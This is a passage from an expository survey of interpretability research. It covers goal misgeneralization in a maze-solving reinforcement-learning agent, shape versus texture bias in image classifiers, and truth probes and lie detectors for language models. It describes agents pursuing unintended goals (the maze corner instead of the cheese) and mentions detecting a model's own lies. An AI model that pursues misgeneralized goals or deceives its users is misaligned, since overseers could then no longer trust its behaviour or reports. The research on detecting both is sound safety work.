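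The agent often behaved as if the cheese were where the cheese was in the other maze. When that position was far from the corner, the agent usually went to the corner, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far away.

A second test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

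| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But swaps that kept the cheese in the same place still had 70% of the effect of random ones, so these channels must also carry other information about the maze. The average may understate the role of the cheese, because it counts a change at the decision square no more than a small change in a dead end.

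Picking channels by eye favours those that look like a map of the cheese. It would miss a position spread thinly across many channels, which a linear probe on all 128 might recover. The researchers acknowledge that they may also have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, so a random set of 11 is not an ideal comparison. A fairer control would use channels that affect the agent's actions just as much but don't appear to track the cheese's position.

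### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues next set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for a chosen part of the maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. They calculated the probability of each correct step along the shortest path to the target, then took the geometric mean. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. If each correct step had a probability of 0.65, the agent would have only about a 1% chance of taking ten in a row. It could still reach the target by a less direct route, but the edits clearly give only partial control over its path.

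Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits for seeking cheese. This is likely, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because a single high activation only roughly copies the pattern that real cheese produces. A better test would copy the complete activations of the 11 channels from the same maze with cheese on the target square. If real cheese still worked better, other parts of the network would have to account for the difference.

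The researchers also edited all 128 channels at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In some mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that encoded a general drive to seek cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was, so this one seems mainly to encode the cheese's location.

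The researchers built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached the extreme top right. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector combined the effects of the two edits. The corner and the cheese therefore seem to influence the agent at least partly separately, and the corner often has the stronger influence when the cheese is far from it.

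### Cheese, target or direction

The 11 channels may encode the position of the agent's target rather than the position of the cheese. When the cheese is the only object in the maze, the two positions are always the same, so researchers can't tell which one the channels encode by moving the cheese.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied a smaller network that had to collect blue, green and red keys in order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, rather than specialising in particular ones. Regions of strongly negative activation marked places the agent still had to visit.

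In a maze where the agent could reach every object, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time. Setting activations to zero in some regions made it avoid those regions, whichever objects were there. These channels therefore seem to encode something closer to "worth visiting" than to "blue key". The maze network could encode its goal differently, but experiments with a second object could test whether its channels track cheese or whatever the agent is pursuing.

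The choice of mazes can also lead researchers to mislabel a channel closer to the output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examined channel 121 in the last convolutional layer of the 5×5 network. In mazes like those used in training, a high total activation at the decision square almost always meant that the route to the cheese went up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the activation was high, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

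Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. When it was highly active in the new mazes, the agent went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right only 33% of the time. "Go up" and "go right" therefore describe these channels better than "the cheese is up" and "the cheese is to the right", although someone who had looked only at training-like mazes could reasonably have chosen the cheese labels.

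Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner of all these mazes, so the agent rarely needed to go up, and removing any push upwards would probably have helped. The experiment confirms that the channel affects the agent's direction, but it doesn't show why the channel is active.

A channel can also represent a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of its channels are active at squares where the agent will later push a box in a particular direction. A researcher who looked only for the current positions of boxes could misread these channels.

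### Whether these are goals

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks like optimisation, without claiming that the network contains a goal. They formalised this by comparing how probable an agent's path is under a set of possible goals and under a set of fixed policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed. But every candidate goal was a single square, so the test couldn't represent an agent that weighs reaching the cheese against reaching a corner.

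Commenters on the blog post by Turner and colleagues debated whether channel 55 is part of the agent's motivation or only encodes its belief about where the cheese is. One commenter replied that any motivation must be built from simpler operations, so a channel that steers the agent towards cheese can be part of one. But editing the channel would redirect the agent under either interpretation, so the edits can't show which is correct. The evidence from the cheese vector suggests that the channel encodes location. A further test would compare the channel's activation in mazes where the agent pursues the cheese with its activation in similar mazes where the agent ignores it.

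The distinction matters because an agent with the right goal can still go to the wrong place if its map is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used nonlinear probes to decode a rough map from a language model navigating a grid. The model's actions broadly fitted this map, so some moves that looked like mistakes on the real grid could make sense given the model's own information.

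When two equally short routes led to the target and one contained a key that was useless for the task, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. A researcher who checked only whether the model reached the target would have missed this bias.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because nobody can say how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food. Similarly, the maze network's goal could be described as "reach the cheese" or "reach the cheese if it is near the corner". But these descriptions predict different behaviour when the cheese is far from the corner, so researchers can compare them without deciding whether either counts as a goal.

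An agent's choices can also be predictable when no single goal has been identified. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never been trained to seek. For 89.7% of new pairs, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

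Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests something similar for the mouse, which may have first learned to go to the corner and then only partly replaced this with going to the cheese. Brown and Young's result makes this more plausible, but their training stages had different targets, while the mouse's target stayed the same.

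Researchers also can't easily predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

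## Conflicting and suppressed cues in image classifiers

A cat in a photograph nearly always has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so researchers usually can't tell from ordinary photographs whether an image classifier relies on shape or texture. On images in which the two conflict, classifiers mostly followed texture, although many researchers had assumed that they recognise objects by shape. Later studies have questioned whether "texture" is the right name for what the classifiers followed.

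### The shape hypothesis

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, use "shape hypothesis" for the older view that the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. Good evidence supported this view. Visualisations of later layers often highlighted object parts, and researchers concluded from one set of experiments that networks learn representations of shape similar to people's.

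Other results fitted badly with the idea that networks classify images by shape. Networks could still classify images with scrambled parts but did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's outline and lose its texture. BagNet, a kind of network that only adds up evidence from small patches, ignores how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, its top five answers included the correct category for 70.0% of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, an ordinary 50-layer network, reached 92.9%.

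Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. Accuracy fell much further for networks than for people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed simply because the images were unfamiliar.

### Images with conflicting cues

They therefore made images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories. Four networks had classified all of these pictures correctly, so if one of them did not use a cue in a combined image, it had at least recognised that cue in the original.

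Style transfer combined the pictures by adjusting an image until a network's activations matched those for the object picture in layout and those for the texture picture in overall statistics, such as which features tend to occur together. Each of the 16 × 16 category pairings had five images, for a total of 1,280. Both cues came from the same category in 80 of these, leaving 1,200 with a conflict.

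People saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 one of 22.1%. Three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither.

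### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the texture bias came from the network's design by replacing the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The BagNet with 9 × 9 patches had an accuracy of only 10.0% on the new images, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough to identify the category.

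Hermann and colleagues found that less drastic changes to training also increase shape bias. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of it, and a small crop of an animal often contains fur but no outline. They used larger crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also trained networks directly on conflict images, and the networks learned to classify by shape about as easily as by texture. The preference for texture therefore seems to depend mainly on the training images.

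### Shape in the hidden layers

A network that answers "elephant" may still encode the cat's outline. Hermann and colleagues tested this with two frozen networks that had been trained on photographs. They trained one linear probe to predict a conflict image's shape category from a network's activations, and another to predict its texture category. Guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time. The table compares the probes at the end of the convolutional layers with the networks' own answers.

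| Network | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, is the more striking case, because shape was easier to decode than texture even though the network's output favoured texture. Part of the gap between the probes and the networks' outputs comes from different training data rather than a preference for one cue. The probes were trained on conflict images and the networks' output layers only on photographs, so the probes did better on both cues. But in ResNet-50 the probe's advantage was about fourfold for shape and only twofold for texture.

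A simple calculation shows how an output can favour one of two encoded variables. Suppose a network has to tell cats from elephants and encodes the evidence from shape as s and the evidence from texture as t, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. Its output score is

score = s + 3t,

and it answers "cat" if the score is positive. In ordinary photographs s and t agree, so the score is +4 or −4 and the answer is always right. Training has no reason to change the weights. For a cat with elephant skin, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, and the network answers "elephant". A probe trained on conflict images with shape labels can put all its weight on s and answer "cat".

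Some shape information also disappears before the output. Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's last layers, and in ResNet-50 after the step that averages each channel over all positions in the image. Averaging keeps a feature's overall strength but discards its location. It also dilutes a feature that is active in a single place, such as one for an ear, more than a feature that is active almost everywhere, such as one for fur.

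Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, studied where and when networks encode shape. They measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated between two versions of the same photograph with different textures, and between images of different objects with the same texture. They estimated that 349 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture, and that after training on stylized images, 536 encode shape and 477 encode texture. Nearly all of the shift toward shape occurred in the last two of the network's five stages.

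These numbers are more useful for comparing networks than for counting neurons. The method assigned 276 shape neurons to the BagNet with 9 × 9 patches, even though those patches are too small to contain an object's outline. Some of these neurons may respond to short edges that the paired images share. The method also converts its scores into shares with a softmax, so every concept gets a share above zero even if no neuron encodes it.

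In a second test, Islam and colleagues trained a small read-out network to mark which pixels belong to an object, using the activations of a frozen ResNet-50. The overlap between the marked area and the true one scored 79.8 out of 100, compared with 58.0 for an untrained network and 82.2 when the whole network was trained on the task. The read-out reached about 97% of its final score when the ResNet-50 had made only 10 of its 90 passes through the training data, so the network seems to learn silhouettes early.

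But the read-out may have used texture to find the silhouettes, since an animal's fur usually differs from the grass behind it. On stylized images, the ImageNet-trained network's score fell to 45.7, while the network trained on stylized images still scored 60.3. When the researchers kept only a fraction of the ImageNet-trained network's neurons, texture neurons also gave better silhouettes than shape neurons. Hermann and colleagues' probes are stronger evidence that networks encode shape, because the texture in their images came from a different category from the shape and could not reveal the right answer.

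### Three faults in the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identify three faults in the original study's design. Their paper's title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, contradicts the original title.

First, the texture cue also carried colour and pieces of contour. The original definition makes this hard to avoid. A bottle, for example, has little texture of its own, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as the "bottle texture", and a network could recognise these by the shape of a single bottle.

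Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture cue took up more of the image. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias became weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret because the two cues were less cleanly separated, but the result suggests that the background contributed to the original scores.

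Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape. This would affect only the human score.

Hermann and colleagues raise a further problem with style transfer. It uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the test images are not independent of the networks being tested. That network's feature statistics partly define "texture" in these images, and they may not match what a person would call texture.

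### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy survives:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original images

They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, then did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from category names instead of icons.

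| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like dependence on texture in the conflict experiment. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. The results for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, were closest to those for people.

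With two cues suppressed at once, networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. But the order depends on the task. Smoothing hurt networks trained on satellite images much more, probably because fields and housing estates differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

### Limits of suppression

Shape was suppressed more strongly than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in an image and 80% of the shape, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape and all of the texture. ResNet-50 therefore lost a fifth of its accuracy when about half the texture was gone, and nearly three-quarters when most of the shape was gone. If losses grew in proportion to the amount removed, complete removal would reduce accuracy by about 43% for texture and 88% for shape. Shape would still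 matter more, but texture would no longer look unimportant. There is no particular reason to expect proportional losses, so these figures only illustrate how much the comparison depends on the strength of each suppression.

The shape and texture measures are also hard to compare. The shape measures compare edge positions, so moving an intact patch counts as destroying the edges inside it, even though an eye or a beak that fits within 37 pixels survives the shuffle. The shuffle can also break up coarse texture, such as large spots or a row of bottles, which the texture measures would hardly register because they cover only fine detail. The test shows that ResNet-50 needs structures wider than one small patch, and some of these could reasonably be called texture.

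Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the patches meet, and a 6 × 6 grid has more of them than a 3 × 3 grid. A useful control would draw similar edges without moving the patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artefacts and also point out that some training methods resemble the suppressions, which may make the modern networks look less dependent on local shape than they are.

### A test with one cue per image

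Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the conflict images are hard for people to read. When 88 people were asked to identify the cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Hermann and colleagues had noticed something similar in the original data, where people told to answer by texture were right 14.2% of the time. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect textures that people couldn't identify.

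Kim and colleagues also object to the formula because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. In a real example from Hermann and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained in the usual way. But the rotation-trained network gave the shape category only slightly more often, for 14.2% of images instead of 13.5%. Most of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which it gave for 29.8% of images instead of 48.2%.

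The third objection is that the test maps a network's output to 16 categories, although the network was trained on 1,000. If the network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, the test may count its second choice, "cat", as a correct response to shape.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement in which each image contains only one cue. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking:

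sensitivity = average of 1 / rank of the correct label

If the correct labels for three images rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For ResNet-50 this was 0.49, close to an even balance, while the conflict images gave 0.77.

Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. But the new preference score compares different objects and never tests conflicting cues, so a network could score 0.49 and still classify by texture whenever shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues also validated their test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape raised the shape score, which assumes those methods work as intended.

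### Later models and blurred images

Larger models score higher on the original conflict test. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 0.60 for a large version of CLIP, 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and 0.99 for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. People score 0.96. Smaller networks still show texture bias, though. On a similar set of conflict images, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard encoders still mostly followed texture, while training with language guidance moved them towards shape.

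Some researchers had attributed Imagen's score to its training as a generator. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the test images for CLIP without changing the network, its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, but its accuracy across a wider set of distorted images fell from 78% to 72%. Blurring also raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-101 to 0.8.

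Blurring the images didn't change the networks, so they must already have been able to use shape. Their shape-bias scores rose because blurring weakened the competing cue. Shape bias therefore depends on the images as well as the network, and it can change a great deal while the network stays the same.

Training a network to generate images may still increase its shape bias. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between generating and classifying images while keeping the network's design and data fixed. Shape bias rose with the weight on generation, to about 0.7 in the best mixtures.

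Models that combine an image encoder with a language model can also encode two cues but favour one in their output. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured shape biases of 52.9% to 73.8% when such models answered multiple-choice questions. They found that the image encoder preserved both cues and that the language model tended to suppress one of them. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% without much change in accuracy.

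### Preference and reliance

The conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue determines the answer when the two disagree. Suppression measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy depends on a cue when the others are still available. These can differ widely in the same network. The network with the score s + 3t follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is zero. But if a filter removes all texture, t becomes 0, the score is s, and every answer is still correct. ResNet-50 could likewise keep 80% of its accuracy without much texture and still follow texture when the cues conflict.

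The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large pieces of the image, so it doesn't depend much on an object's overall outline. This is evidence against the original shape hypothesis, which held that networks assemble parts into whole objects. The remaining dispute is whether the smaller structures that networks use are textures or local shapes.

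The label "texture" looks doubtful here because the texture cue in the conflict images also contained local shapes. The blurring results, however, support the label. A slightly weaker blur than the one Wolff and colleagues used on CLIP leaves 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape, by Burgert and colleagues' measures. If blurring removes most of a network's "texture" answers, those answers probably depended on fine detail. But small contours are also fine detail, and this evidence comes from different networks.

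*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests overall shape more cleanly. It uses 72 pairs of images that arrange the same pieces into two different animals, so a classifier can tell the animals apart only by the arrangement. However, rearranging pieces cannot separate texture from local shape, because each piece contains both.

A more direct test would apply the suppressions to the original texture pictures. If a network still recognises a crowd of bottles after smoothing, but not after a shuffle with pieces smaller than one bottle, it was using the bottles' shape. If it still recognises elephant skin after the same shuffle, but not after smoothing, it was using texture for that category. The network could easily use shape for one category and texture for the other, and a single shape bias averaged over all 16 categories would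 then combine two different variables.

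## Transfer tests of truth probes in language models

The conflict images tested classifiers by combining the shape of one category with the texture of another, and researchers can test truth probes in a similar way with sentences. A simple true statement such as "Paris is in France" also names two things that belong together, looks plausible and matches what most people believe, so a probe that detects any of these properties may appear to detect truth. A transfer test trains a probe on one set of statements and tests it on another in which some of these properties do not coincide with truth.

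### Negated statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained nonlinear probes to recognise true statements on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on topics left out of the training data. They also negated some test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

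| Test statements | Trained on affirmative statements | Some negated statements added |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that scored 82% on facts and ignored "not" would score 18% on their negations. The scores on negated facts lie between 18% and 50%, so negation did affect the probes' answers, but too weakly to reverse them reliably.

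Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative statements. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data didn't help much with negated facts, even though the training data now also included the affirmative version of every test fact. But the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could get many of them wrong and still fit the data well overall.

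### Truth multiplied by polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

activation = average + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction along which true and false swap sides when the statement contains "not". As with colour in Othello, τp is a product of two variables, but here the model encodes the product along a direction of its own. The last column of the table shows a probe that gives the product twice as much weight as truth.

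| Statement | τ | p | τp | Score τ + 2τp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In the affirmative rows, τ and τp are equal, so training on affirmative statements alone doesn't determine how a probe divides its weight between the two. This probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the training data had equal numbers of all four cases, τp would match τ only half the time, so using τp would help little.

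The product is +1 whenever the sentence names a city with its own country, regardless of what the sentence says about them. A probe trained on affirmative statements may therefore detect whether two things belong together.

Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a detector built from the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. In 52 realistic scenarios in which the model itself might lie, the detector was 95% accurate (± 2 points), compared with 79% (± 8 points) for ordinary logistic regression.

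A reader of the summary asked whether t_G might mix truth with something else, such as the statement's language. If all the training statements are in English, "true" and "true if English, false if French" would produce the same labels. Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule out such mixtures, but the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the model's own lies.

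### How truth directions change between layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi probed every layer of four models and found that the share of truth-related variance explained by each of the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, t_P explained about 38% of this variance at layer 7 and t_G only 9%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P explained less.

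Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities showed the same change. From layer 8, they separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. A researcher who chose a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could therefore easily have picked one where the probe failed on negated statements.

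Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but this isn't quite right either. Every training sentence was affirmative, so polarity alone could not have separated the true ones from the false ones, but the product of truth value and polarity (τp) could have.

Counting is a harder test than negation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC of about 1.0, while those trained and tested on lists of five reached only about 0.75. Most of the drop came at three cities, where checking whether every listed city is in the country no longer gives the answer. A probe trained on lists of two and tested on lists of five scored about 0.6. These low scores may mean that the model never computed whether the statements were true, leaving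 no truth value for any probe to find.

### Searching for truth without labels

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and a probe trained on human labels may learn human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by using logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they expected few other features in a model to have this property. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

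1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out with each answer: x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability p, minimising the sum of two losses:

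consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

5. Answer "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the average in the last step is 0.85. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. The losses don't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

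CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at 82–84%. CCS seemed able to recover what a model "knows" even when its output was wrong.

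### Random words and a character's opinion

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on facts and their negations. The losses were very low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". Outputs like these bring both losses close to zero.

Step 3 should have prevented this. The subtraction gives both groups the same average score from a linear probe, before scores are converted to probabilities, which makes such a clean split very hard. But the probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer and could use other differences, such as how widely each group's activations vary. The hidden layer is probably not the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed near chance with other methods too.

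Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses can't distinguish knowledge from other features of the questions. For any yes-or-no feature h, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. These outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. The proof doesn't show that training produces such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with features of their own.

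"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each film review appeared in two versions, one labelled "positive" and one "negative", and both ended with the same word, chosen at random from "Banana" and "Shed". CCS classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. A probe that detected only this word would have given both versions of a review the same score and failed CCS's consistency test, so the activations must have encoded some combination of the word and the label.

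In a more realistic version, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may detect only whether the label repeats the word in Alice's sentence, rather than her opinion. Exactly one of the two labels repeats that word, so a probe that detects repetition also satisfies the losses.

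In a further experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt included no opinion about the test text. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while their accuracy on other topics stayed fairly high. Burns and colleagues' misleading prompts had not had this effect, but they tested a different model, and their prompts gave no reason for the wrong answers.

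Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still encoded the right answer, but CCS found a different variable. Logical consistency seems to have had little effect on which variable it found. Scott Emmons had calculated from the original results that a method without either of CCS's losses, which splits the paired activations along their direction of greatest variation, was 97–98% as effective as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to give the same answers. Both therefore seem to find whatever varies most between the pairs, whether or not that is truth.

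Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its own label-free method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, because the word had no bearing on how the model rated poems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) built datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth, the classes are unbalanced, or some questions have no clear answer. It also tested methods that train on easy, labelled questions and apply the result to hard ones. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

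### Likely statements and familiar wording

Language models learn to predict text, so a truth probe might detect how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in". Likelihood thus follows the same pattern as Bürger and colleagues' product of truth and polarity, and may be part of what their t_P direction encodes.

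As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes did well on translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are unlikely. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the larger models, so they can't be detecting only likelihood.

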